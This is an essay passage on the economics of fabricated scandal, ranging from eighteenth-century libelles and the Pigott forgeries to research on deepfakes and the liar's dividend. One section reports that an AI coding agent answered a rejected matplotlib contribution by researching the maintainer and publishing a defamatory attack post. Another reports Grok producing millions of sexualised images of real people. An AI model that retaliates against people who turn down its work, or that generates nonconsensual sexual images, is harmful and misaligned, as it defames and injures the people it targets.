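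The ranking seems sound for that narrower purpose. It is good evidence that booksellers throughout provincial France expected libelles to sell. It is much weaker evidence about *Le Gazetier cuirassé* itself, because a book's rank doesn't give the number of copies, and a single table covering two decades doesn't show when each book was popular. The book's five editions are better evidence that it found readers, as are the earnings of more than £800 that the magazine Standpoint credits to Morande.

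### Whether more false stories mean more readers

The unfilled orders suggest that some French readers wanted more scandal than the trade could deliver. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that the supply of misinformation today already meets demand, and that fears about generative AI are therefore overblown.

They reason that extra false stories will spread only if such stories are scarce or if people want more than they can find. False stories are not scarce, since misinformation was cheap to make before AI and a great deal of it goes unnoticed online. There also seems to be little unmet demand. Misinformation is free and easy to find, yet the average internet user comes across very little of it, and a small group of very active users accounts for most of what people consume. Those users have the same access as everyone else, but they tend to be strong partisans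 or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are likewise available everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

Another premise is that one false story can usually stand in for another. People who seek out misinformation want support for a broad narrative, and existing stories already provide it. The last premise is that attention is finite. A story affects nobody until somebody sees it, only so many stories can go viral, and AI does not give people more time to read. Most of the extra stories will therefore go unseen. On this view, the cost of reaching people limits misinformation, and AI does not change the systems that deliver content to them.

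They argue that better-made falsehoods would not change the conclusion much, because most people get nearly all their news from mainstream outlets, which can also use AI. To tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than it increased the appeal of reliable content.

The argument is persuasive about misinformation as a whole, at least in the wealthy democracies that supplied most of the evidence, but it is weaker for attacks on particular people. Someone who despises a minister may be satisfied with any of the many existing stories about him. No false stories exist about most private individuals, and for parents at a school, a rumour about a senator is no substitute for one about the head teacher.

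Finite attention limits how much falsehood the public reads, but not who gets smeared. If a new smear only displaces an older one, the public reads no more falsehood than before, but the newly accused person is worse off. Simon, Altay and Mercier could therefore be right about the total even if AI changes who gets attacked.

### AI images in the 2025 Canadian election

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, measured how far AI-made images spread between 24 and 29 April 2025, the days around the vote. They used election keywords and political forums to collect 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit, leaving out X reposts and X accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They used a detector trained on more than five million images to identify the AI-made ones. It correctly classified 99.2 per cent of the real images and 77.9 per cent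 of the fakes in a test on 1,220 hand-checked images from the same platforms. Another AI model sorted the flagged posts by apparent purpose.

The detector flagged 5.9 per cent of the images, or about 11,000. If its error rates in the test held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 6.6 per cent, because the fakes it missed would outnumber the real images it wrongly flagged. X had the highest rate, at 7.9 per cent. The study counts any AI-generated image as a deepfake, including jokes and illustrations that would fool nobody. About half of the deepfakes it found were benign or had nothing to do with politics.

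Six months after the election, the flagged deepfake posts had attracted only 0.5 per cent of the views on X, and the average one had less than a tenth of the views of the average other post. Politically harmful deepfakes had attracted 0.1 per cent, and defamatory and hateful images drew especially few views. Deletion does not explain this, since 13.8 per cent of the deepfake posts had disappeared by then, against 13.0 per cent of the others.

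Realistic fabrications, such as images made to look like news photographs, were less common but drew more views than most other categories, excluding benign and non-political images. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few believable forgeries rather than from a large number of AI images.

These results fit the claim that distribution is the bottleneck, but they do not prove that synthetic images fail because they are synthetic. Most accounts that posted many deepfakes had small followings, and small accounts get few views whatever they post. The "defamatory" category also included open mockery, which is often satire. The realistic fabrications are closer to the forged evidence a character assassin would want, so the low average probably understates how far a good forgery could spread. A study of public images also cannot detect smears shared in private group chats.

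### Feeds, personas and fake accounts

Booksellers could not return unsold copies of a libelle, so Rigaud usually ordered no more than half a dozen of any title. An unsuccessful post costs its author nothing beyond what they spent making it. Recommendation feeds also show users posts from accounts they do not follow, which gives an unknown attacker some chance of reaching a large audience.

This makes cheap fabrication a partial substitute for paying to reach people. Suppose, for illustration, that one post in a thousand takes off. A thousand attempts would cost $440 at Musser's average of $0.44 for a post written by a person, and $15 at the 1.5 cents per post in the last section's fully automated example. An eighteenth-century printer had no equivalent, because each new libelle had to be typeset. The method already works for some purposes. Livernoche and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Renée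 DiResta and Josh Goldstein of Facebook pages that mass-produce eye-catching AI images to gain followers and money. The Canadian figures suggest that political smears seldom do so well.

One attacker could also run dozens of accounts that seem to belong to unconnected people discussing the same scandal, because the small language models that Olejnik tested could each keep up several different characters. A feed that favours posts with many replies might then show the scandal to real users. In the past, running this many accounts took a staff, as it did for the Russian propaganda outfits in Musser's data.

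But the accounts themselves still cost money. Platforms often require a phone number to open one, and a language model does not make phone numbers cheaper. An account with real followers takes time to build or has to be bought, and the operator must replace it if the platform closes it. AI personas therefore remove most of the labour of running a fake crowd but not the cost of getting accounts and keeping them open, and they talk only to one another until a real person joins in.

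### Attacks that need only one reader

Some attackers do not need to reach strangers. Someone who wants a teacher dismissed may only have to convince the head of the school, who can be reached with one email. In the entry condition, n is then 1, c is close to zero, and v, the gain from each believer, may be very large.

If a reader has a one-in-five chance of believing the story and the expected penalty is 20, an attack that costs 1,000 to fabricate is worth making only if convincing that reader is worth more than 5,100 to the attacker. If fabrication costs 10, the threshold falls to 150. Fabrication was nearly all of the original cost, so making it cheaper affects this attacker's decision far more than it would affect an attacker who also had to pay to reach 10,000 readers.

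Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that alarm about misinformation can overshadow nonconsensual pornography, which harms women even when it does not spread widely. They also argue that attention is scarce, but that scarcity does little to protect a victim whose employer reads every complaint about staff. Anonymous letters to employers have always been cheap, so AI makes the most difference when the attacker wants to enclose a forged photograph or recording.

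## Why fabricated scandal is believed or dismissed

Not everyone who sees an attack believes it. In the entry condition, b is the share who do. An attacker can raise b with better evidence or a trusted person to vouch for the story. The libellistes mostly had neither, so they relied on what their readers already knew or suspected about the court.

### Morande's guessing game

In the preface to *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, Morande admitted that some items were false and left the sorting to people in high society, who could tell truth from lies because they used both so often. In his best-known footnote he wrote that half of an article was true, but he never revealed which half. He wrote that another story might well not have happened, but "we can be sure that it is not completely false".

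Darnton compares Morande's book to the word games in literary reviews. The *Mercure de France*, the most widely read periodical in the kingdom, printed riddles in every issue and the answers in the next. Morande included a section of "enigmatic news". One item described a cheeky, perfidious villain who passed himself off as an enlightened genius, and the key identified him as Maupeou, the chancellor. Another described a countess who gave up on making a prince and settled for "a little bishop". Only a reader who followed court gossip would have known that she was the comtesse de la Marck, whose husband was impotent and whose lover was an archbishop.

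The preface admitted that the book contained falsehoods, which probably made it hard to disprove, since a reader who caught Morande in one had learned nothing new. Some items were common knowledge, such as the king's attachment to his mistress and his dogs, and these made it easier to believe stories that no outsider could check. The word "anecdotes" in the subtitle also helped, because in the eighteenth century it meant secret history, or real events that official accounts left out.

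We don't know how many readers believed any of the book's stories. Voltaire called it a satanic work full of atrocious and absurd calumny, which Darnton takes as a sign of its power to shock, but Voltaire was shocked by stories he thought were lies.

### The Pigott letters

A forger who wanted people to believe a precise charge needed more than hints. On 18 April 1887 The Times printed a facsimile of a letter apparently signed by Charles Stewart Parnell, the leader of the Irish nationalists in the House of Commons. It concerned the Phoenix Park murders of 1882, when assassins in Dublin killed Lord Frederick Cavendish, the chief secretary for Ireland, and his senior official, Thomas Burke. Parnell had publicly condemned the murders, but in the letter he seemed to apologise for doing so and to say that Burke had got what he deserved. That night the Commons voted on a bill to give the authorities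 in Ireland stronger powers.

Richard Pigott, a Dublin journalist who was short of money, had forged the letter and several others. He sold them to Edward Caulfield Houston, the secretary of a unionist association, who sold them on to The Times. The newspaper compared the handwriting with samples of Parnell's but did not press Houston on where the letters came from.

Parnell told the Commons the same day that the letter was a forgery, and few of his opponents believed him. He was cleared only because the case eventually went before a special commission of three judges. In February 1889 his barrister, Sir Charles Russell, asked Pigott to write down some words, including "hesitancy". Pigott wrote "hesitency", a mistake that also appeared in one of the letters. Within days he confessed, fled to Madrid and shot himself when the police came for him.

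The Times paid Parnell £5,000 to settle his libel action, and historians usually put its total costs at around £200,000. Parnell had lived with the accusation for 22 months. A modern forger with a language model would not make a spelling mistake, as Pigott did, but could still be caught by being asked how he came to have the letters. The Times failed to ask Pigott this in 1887, and he could not have explained it.

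### The Tydings photograph

Senator Millard Tydings, a Maryland Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that investigated Joseph McCarthy's claims about communists in the State Department. In July 1950 the subcommittee called the claims a fraud and a hoax. McCarthy's staff then helped Tydings's Republican opponent, John Marshall Butler. Shortly before the November election, Butler's side sent voters a four-page tabloid called *From the Record*. One picture seemed to show Tydings listening closely to Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party.

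Staff of the Washington Times-Herald, a newspaper friendly to McCarthy, had made the picture by joining a 1938 photograph of Tydings to a separate one of Browder. The tabloid carried the name of Young Democrats for Butler, as though members of Tydings's own party were vouching for it. The picture also had some basis in fact, because Browder had testified before the subcommittee.

The caption called the image a "composite picture", and the newspaper's staff explained to Senate investigators how they had made it, so no one like Russell was needed to expose it. In 1951 the investigators strongly condemned the campaign. Butler's campaign manager pleaded guilty to breaking Maryland's election law and paid a $5,000 fine, but Butler kept the seat, which he had won by about 43,000 votes. Maryland's Democratic governor lost by a much wider margin on the same day, so Tydings might have lost even without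 the photograph.

The Times suffered because it had staked its reputation on Pigott's letters. No institution had vouched for the Tydings picture, so exposing it as a fake did little harm to the people behind it. An anonymous account that posts a deepfake has even less to lose, although people also have less reason to trust it.

### Fake video against the same story in words

A recording may need no sponsor if people trust what they see. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren made with a professional actor and industry partners. In autumn 2020 they showed a representative sample of 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented Warren scandal as video, audio or text. According to *Political deepfake videos no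 more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, 42 per cent of those who saw the video believed it, compared with 44 per cent for the audio and 42 per cent for the text.

The video also made people like Warren less. Nieman Lab, covering an early draft of the paper, reported a drop of 4.53 points on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer". An ordinary campaign attack ad lowered her rating by about as much.

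In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) tested whether a deepfake changed attitudes to the person shown. In October 2019 they showed 278 Dutch participants a five-second clip of a leading Christian Democrat, either as broadcast or with a fake joke about Christ's crucifixion. People who saw the fake rated him 4.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.62 among those who saw the original, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings of his party did not differ significantly. Only 12 people said the clip looked manipulated, even though Dobber and colleagues admit that the politician's mouth sometimes moved like a ventriloquist's dummy.

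The researchers had expected the joke to hurt the politician most among Christians, but the clear drop in opinion of him was among people with no religion. They found a larger effect among very religious people who had previously voted for his party, but that group had 24 members, too few to be strong evidence.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether video does more harm than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found in a sample of 2,085 that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged reputations and text-only fakes did not. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes an Irish study in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate made people less willing to vote for the politicians shown, but not consistently more so than the same claims in plain text. The deepfakes did create more false memories.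 About 6 per cent of people who read the text later remembered the invented event as real, compared with 14 per cent of those who saw the homemade deepfakes and 25 per cent of those who saw a better one from a paid service.

Most of these studies used weaker generators than attackers have now. Dobber and colleagues trained their models on about 25 hours of video and 12 hours of audio, and the result was dummy-like. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that visible flaws in deepfakes made viewers trust a video's message less, but even those deepfakes date from 2023. As the flaws disappear, this loss of trust should too. The 2020 finding that video and text did equally well is therefore a poor guide to 2026, and video probably has more of an advantage today.

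But better video does not make an absurd story plausible. In a second task, participants in Barari and colleagues' study tried to tell real clips from fakes. Only 21 per cent identified a fake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax, while 89 per cent spotted a fake of President Trump announcing his resignation. Forgers therefore face much the same limit as Morande, since the stories that would do the most damage are often the hardest to believe.

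Specialists are more worried about video than the 2020 results would suggest. In a survey reported in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 54 specialists rated the threat from political deepfake video at an average of 6.31 out of 7. Only about 12 per cent of those contacted replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to do so.

### Whether warnings undo the damage

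The EU's disclosure rules assume that people will discount a video once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested the assumption in three experiments. For the first two they filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who admits in a bar to taking a bribe. They then made a deepfake of the scene with another man's face, and a control version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". These are the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 275 participants:

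| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Statement that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Telling viewers outright that the video was a deepfake removed about 63 per cent of its effect, measured against the average of −0.29 among people who saw the control version. Of the 47 people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake, 45 per cent still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Half of those who accepted the warning still thought her guilty because of the video.

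These figures may exaggerate the problem. Carter is fictional, so participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story rather than as evidence about a real person. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each in the second experiment.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In a video, an AI-generated witness named a fictional politician as the driver in a hit-and-run. A deepfake warning reduced belief in his guilt but did not eliminate it. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. Combining the warning with the unfavourable introduction cut the video's effect by only about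 half, compared with introducing the witness as a doctor and giving no warning.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people fall back on a retracted accusation because the retraction leaves a gap in their understanding of what happened and they have nothing better to fill it. If so, when a fake video shows a politician driving, evidence of who was really driving would clear the politician more effectively than a label on the video.

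The pattern also appears with real politicians. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* covers a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Support for the politicians fell even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact checks did not fully restore it. Dan also found that journalists' fact checks reduced the harm.

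Labels do even less for written arguments. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which the label did not change how persuasive policy messages were, though most participants believed it. That is not unreasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A scandal is different because it depends on whether the alleged event happened.

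### How well people spot synthetic video

Someone has to identify a deepfake before anyone can label it. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 adults aged 21 to 40 to each judge four short clips of public figures, two real and two fake. Participants correctly identified 79 per cent of the real clips and 72 per cent of the deepfakes, and their average confidence was about 3.6 out of 5 for both.

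More than a quarter of the deepfakes passed as real with a young, mostly educated audience. Chen and Goh used face swaps and lip-synced clips from public sources such as YouTube. These techniques alter existing footage, and viewers probably do worse with the best new generators, which can create a whole scene. They may also do worse with clips of strangers, since they cannot judge whether the words sound like the person. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, found that people had more trouble spotting political deepfakes with the best synthetic voices than the same deepfakes with voice actors.

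### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend, a term Chesney and Citron coined in 2019 (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), depends on people doubting genuine evidence. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, tried to exploit such doubt when he called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured how much politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician blamed misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents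 and called on supporters to rally. In the main comparisons, the control group saw no response from the politician.

When participants read about the scandal in text, claiming that nobody can know what is true raised the politician's support by 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.24 in an exact repeat. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who saw no response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read either response. In another experiment, politicians who claimed that nobody can know what is true won more support than those who apologised.

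Both kinds of claim mostly failed to raise support when participants watched the scandal on video. Neither had a significant effect in February 2021. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to uncertainty still had no significant effect. Schiff and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the change, including the recent midterm elections and growing awareness of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent between the two experiments.

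The reassuring result for video is no longer reliable, because both tests took place before convincing fake video was cheap to make, when viewers had good reason to think a clip of a politician speaking was real. The dividend for text is more likely to have lasted, since people have always been able to make up quotations.

Lying also helped politicians, though it didn't consistently make people less sure that the scandal had happened. Some supporters may have wanted a reason to stay loyal. Innocent people may gain little from telling the truth, as Parnell found when he denounced the forged letter on the day it appeared.

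### What a recording proves when fakes are common

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows why cheap forgery should weaken true and false accusations alike. It starts with the odds that a person is guilty and multiplies them by how much likelier the evidence is if the person is guilty than if the person is innocent:

odds after = odds before × P(recording | guilty) / P(recording | innocent)

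Suppose, using invented numbers, that one official in ten takes bribes, so the odds of guilt before any evidence are 1 to 9. A genuine recording comes out for 20 per cent of the guilty officials. While forgery is difficult, a convincing fake comes out for one official in a thousand, guilty or innocent. A guilty official then has a 1 − (0.8 × 0.999) = 0.2008 chance of facing a recording, real or fake, and an innocent one has a 0.001 chance. A recording is therefore about 200 times likelier if the official is guilty, which raises the odds of guilt to about 22 to 1, so a viewer should be 96 per cent sure the official takes bribes.

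Suppose forgery becomes easy and fakes come out for one official in twenty. The chance that a recording appears becomes 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24 for a guilty official and 0.05 for an innocent one. A recording is then only 4.8 times as likely if the official is guilty, and the viewer should be 35 per cent sure of guilt.

Viewers cannot tell which recordings are real, so a whistleblower with a genuine recording loses as much credibility as a forger. This loss of credibility makes forgery less worthwhile, but it also lets guilty officials dismiss real recordings as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

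How far belief falls depends on what the viewer thought beforehand:

| Belief in guilt before the recording | After it, when fakes are rare | After it, when fakes are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (a supporter) | 67 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent (a neutral) | 96 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 50 per cent (an enemy) | 99.5 per cent | 83 per cent |

Outside checks can restore much of a recording's lost value as evidence. Suppose an expert who examines the original phone would pass 90 per cent of genuine recordings and 10 per cent of forgeries. A neutral viewer who learns that the recording passed should be about 80 per cent sure, even when fakes are common. This helps people with real evidence, if they can afford a check and the public trusts whoever does it.

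Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that deepfakes do not necessarily make all video suspect, and that recordings do not override all other evidence anyway. For example, viewers can assume that a broadcaster's footage contains few fakes and an anonymous account's contains many, so a rise in anonymous forgeries need not discredit the broadcaster.

People may not adjust as the formula requires, either. Groh and colleagues found that changing the proportion of fakes did not significantly affect how well participants told real speeches from fabricated ones. But viewers could become more suspicious of everything without that ability changing. In the more relevant John Carter experiment, merely reminding people that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating based on the genuine video from 2.18 to 1.49.

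### Belief and prior hostility

The quality of the evidence may matter less than whether people already dislike the target. Barari and colleagues showed participants real leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20 per cent of Democrats did. Flattering footage also divided people by party, with 81 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats accepting a genuine clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19. In the Dutch experiment, the fake changed ratings of the politician only among people who had not voted for his party, while those who had voted for it rated him almost the same whether they saw the fake (4.89) or the original (4.95).

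On this view, a forgery mostly gives people an excuse to believe what they already wanted to. It would then do little to the target's reputation, because the people who accept it already thought badly of the target. Cheap forgery should make this more common, judging by the Bayesian table. After seeing the same recording, the supporter and the enemy end up 32 points apart when fakes are rare and 78 points apart when fakes are common.

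Hostility does not explain everything, though. The Dutch viewers who thought less of the politician had not voted for his party, but many of them may have had no strong feelings about him. The liar's dividend for text appeared among both supporters and opponents. Strong enough evidence can also change minds across party lines, as Pigott's confession did when members of the Commons rose to applaud Parnell.

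Hostility matters least when the audience has never heard of the person attacked. Participants in the experiments had no opinion of John Carter, yet those who saw the deepfake without a warning rated his guilt above 2 out of 3 on average. A head teacher who receives a forged recording of a new staff member is in a similar position, with no party loyalty to the victim and little besides the recording to judge by.

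## Who is worth attacking

Libellistes wrote about kings, ministers and royal mistresses rather than private people, even though an audience that knows nothing about the victim is easy to mislead. A printed book had to find buyers, and few people will pay to read about the vices of someone they have never heard of.

### Buyers for a printed scandal

A printer did not need very many buyers to break even. A thousand copies of a pamphlet as long as the *Vie secrète de Pierre Manuel* cost at most 112 livres at Neuchâtel prices, which the printer recovered after 448 sales if peddlers paid 5 sous a copy. A provincial notary might well have had 448 acquaintances, but they could hear a scandal about him for nothing, and nobody in the next town would have wanted to read it. A scandal about Madame du Barry sold anywhere people read French, and a collection of anecdotes about her came near the top of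 Darnton's ranking.

Famous victims were also easier to write about, because libellistes could copy court gossip from one another. A libelliste attacking an unknown person would have had to find out everything himself, and only a handful of people would have bought the result.

### Verses against the neighbours

Attackers who did not use a printer could target anyone. In England around 1600, people wrote rude verses about their neighbours, impersonated them and staged mock ceremonies at their expense. Egan's *Libel in the Provinces* describes how they read or sang these libels to crowds in marketplaces, shops and churches, posted copies on market crosses and front doors, and scattered others on the road. Egan credits the historian Adam Fox with showing how far spoken and written culture overlapped in these attacks, which meant that people who could not read could still enjoy them. Evidence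 of the attacks survives because victims sued in Star Chamber, a royal court made up mostly of the monarch's councillors, where truth was no defence.

In 1607 Philip Chichester, a gentleman of Melbury Osmond in Dorset, sued the parish clerk, Henry Symons, over a poem of 149 lines. It accused Chichester of theft, murder, and sexual misconduct with the wives and daughters of prominent local men. A smith had found it in the church, sealed like a letter and addressed to Symons, who denied writing it. By his own account, Symons showed it to six people, including his father-in-law and two brothers-in-law, to ask what he should do with it. One brother-in-law copied it, and another clerk made a second copy in case the poem mentioned him. After three or four days Symons took the original to his patron, Sir John Strangways. Symons told the court he believed some of the charges.

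Symons had good reason to present himself as a worried man asking for advice. Still, it is plausible, as Egan argues, that the poem spread because people wanted to work out whether it was true. They could only try to work this out because they knew Chichester.

Local officials had the same problem. Sir Richard Hawkins, the vice-admiral of Devon, complained that three men in Plymouth had set out in 1606 to get him removed from his post. Their libel was unwritten. By his account, they carried off a chest of sugar he had confiscated on suspicion of piracy and made mock proclamations calling him a "favorer" of pirates.

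Handwritten verse also attacked the famous. Early Stuart Libels' *Introduction*, by Alastair Bellany and Andrew McRae, presents about 350 political poems from manuscripts of the period, many of them about national figures such as the Duke of Buckingham, the king's favourite. Readers copied these into personal anthologies, sometimes for decades. In the 1630s, people were still copying a comic poem about a 1607 fart in the House of Commons. Early Stuart Libels leaves out the provincial poems in Star Chamber records, partly because they typically did not appear in the anthologies. Copying either kind took the same ink and paper, so the difference in reach probably came from how many people cared about the victim.

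A neighbour's attack therefore took little effort, but it went no further than the neighbourhood. The neighbour had nothing to research, because he already knew whom the victim had quarrelled with and who might be sleeping with whom. Court records probably also overstate the typical victim's social rank, because Chichester and Hawkins were gentlemen who could afford to sue, and a labourer who heard a song about himself usually could not.

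### Scott Shambaugh and the coding agent

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. It has about 130 million downloads a month, but few people outside software would have known its maintainers' names. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code that sped up one operation by 36 per cent. The account belonged to an AI agent, a language model that can operate a computer by itself. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier.

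Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib required a human who understood any new code, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and attributing his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. The post mixed facts from his record with invented details, and used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this".

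*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post by the agent, lists the steps of the attack. The agent searched GitHub, the site that hosts the project, for Shambaugh's earlier work and found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind. One gave a speedup of 25 per cent, less than the agent's 36, and the agent used this to accuse him of hypocrisy. It then published the attack on its own website and linked to it under the closed proposal. By this account, everything from the first submission onwards took two hours. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

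It is uncertain how far a person directed this. Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found that it continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. Such regular activity is good evidence that software was operating the account, but its owner could still have sent it an instruction shortly before the attack.

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software and claimed to have sent it mostly replies of five to ten words, including an instruction to answer comments without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

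The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down when it is right and not to be "an asshole". It contains no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down was added.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are one well-informed person's guesses. Nobody can verify the operator's statement, the personality file may be invented, and the only logs cover the account's activity on GitHub, not messages between the operator and the agent.

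Others doubted the story from the start. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026), written before the operator came forward, asked whether the whole thing was a laboratory test and whether Shambaugh was part of it. The operator's statement, if true, rules that out. It also partly supports the larger complaint that machine autonomy tends to disappear once people see the instructions, because the operator had told the agent to blog often and to handle replies itself. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* had described a template on the agent's blog with blanks for each day's "key insight", as if someone had told it to report discoveries whether or not it had made any.

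Whether the operator ordered the attack matters less to the economics than one might expect. If the operator is telling the truth, nobody weighed the gain against the cost, so the entry condition, which assumes that somebody decides, does not apply in the usual way. If the operator did order it, a person with a trivial grievance got a researched denunciation by typing a line or two. A human programmer could have written something similar in an afternoon, but few would spend that long retaliating for a rejected code change.

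Shambaugh writes that targeted defamation of this kind used to be "generally reserved for public figures", but Philip Chichester's case suggests otherwise. The attack on Shambaugh was unusual because it came from outside his circle, over a single closed proposal, and still drew on years of his work.

The damage from the attack is harder to judge. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The technology site Ars Technica then ran a story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw it. But Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual in his case. He knew how such agents worked and replied the same day. His reply also drew a large audience because an attack by an AI was news. Once such attacks are common, victims will probably not get that audience, though the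 attacks may find few readers too.

### Sexual images of private people

Shambaugh's is a single case, but fake sexual images of real people number in the millions. In 1862 two forgers in Rome went to the trouble of making a false nude of a queen. At its peak in 2023 MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 individuals. That is about eleven videos each, which suggests that their makers kept targeting the same people.

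Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made the process much easier. Late in December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results in public. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

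The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, separately estimated how many were sexual.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
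| Share of images | At least 41 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. The Center's analysis also relied partly on AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, of which 101 probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images from those eleven days, that is about 23,000 images of children. Because the sample had so few such cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone.

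Both totals include pictures that harmed nobody. The Center counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would be included, and neither method could separate out pictures made with consent. The comparison with MrDeepfakes is also loose, because a still picture of someone in a bikini is milder than a pornographic video. Even if nine-tenths of the images in the lower estimate were harmless, 180,000 would remain from nine days.

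The victims included very famous people. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* lists Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, among those in the Center's sample. It also mentions a schoolgirl whose selfie Grok altered to put her in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses alongside women who seemed to be everyday users of X. Neither estimate gives the proportion of victims who were not well known or counts local officials separately. Subtracting one total from the other would not give the share who were women, because the two estimates used different methods.

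Most of these pictures were probably not attempts at character assassination. Grok posted them under its own name, usually in answer to a visible request, so viewers could tell they were fake. Many users presumably wanted titillation or a joke. The victims had to live with the pictures whatever the motive, and one woman wrote to Grok, "Immediately delete this". Such a picture becomes forged evidence once someone crops it and sends it to the victim's school or employer without saying where it came from.

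### When an unknown victim becomes worth attacking

Fabricating material about a little-known victim involves two kinds of work, finding out about the person and making the text or picture. Neighbours could do the first with almost no effort, but a stranger used to need a great deal. The Cyberbullying Research Center estimates that compiling a dossier from someone's posts, pictures and videos could take an attacker days or weeks, and that generative AI does it in minutes. Making a fake nude takes even less research, because the victim has often already posted the photograph.

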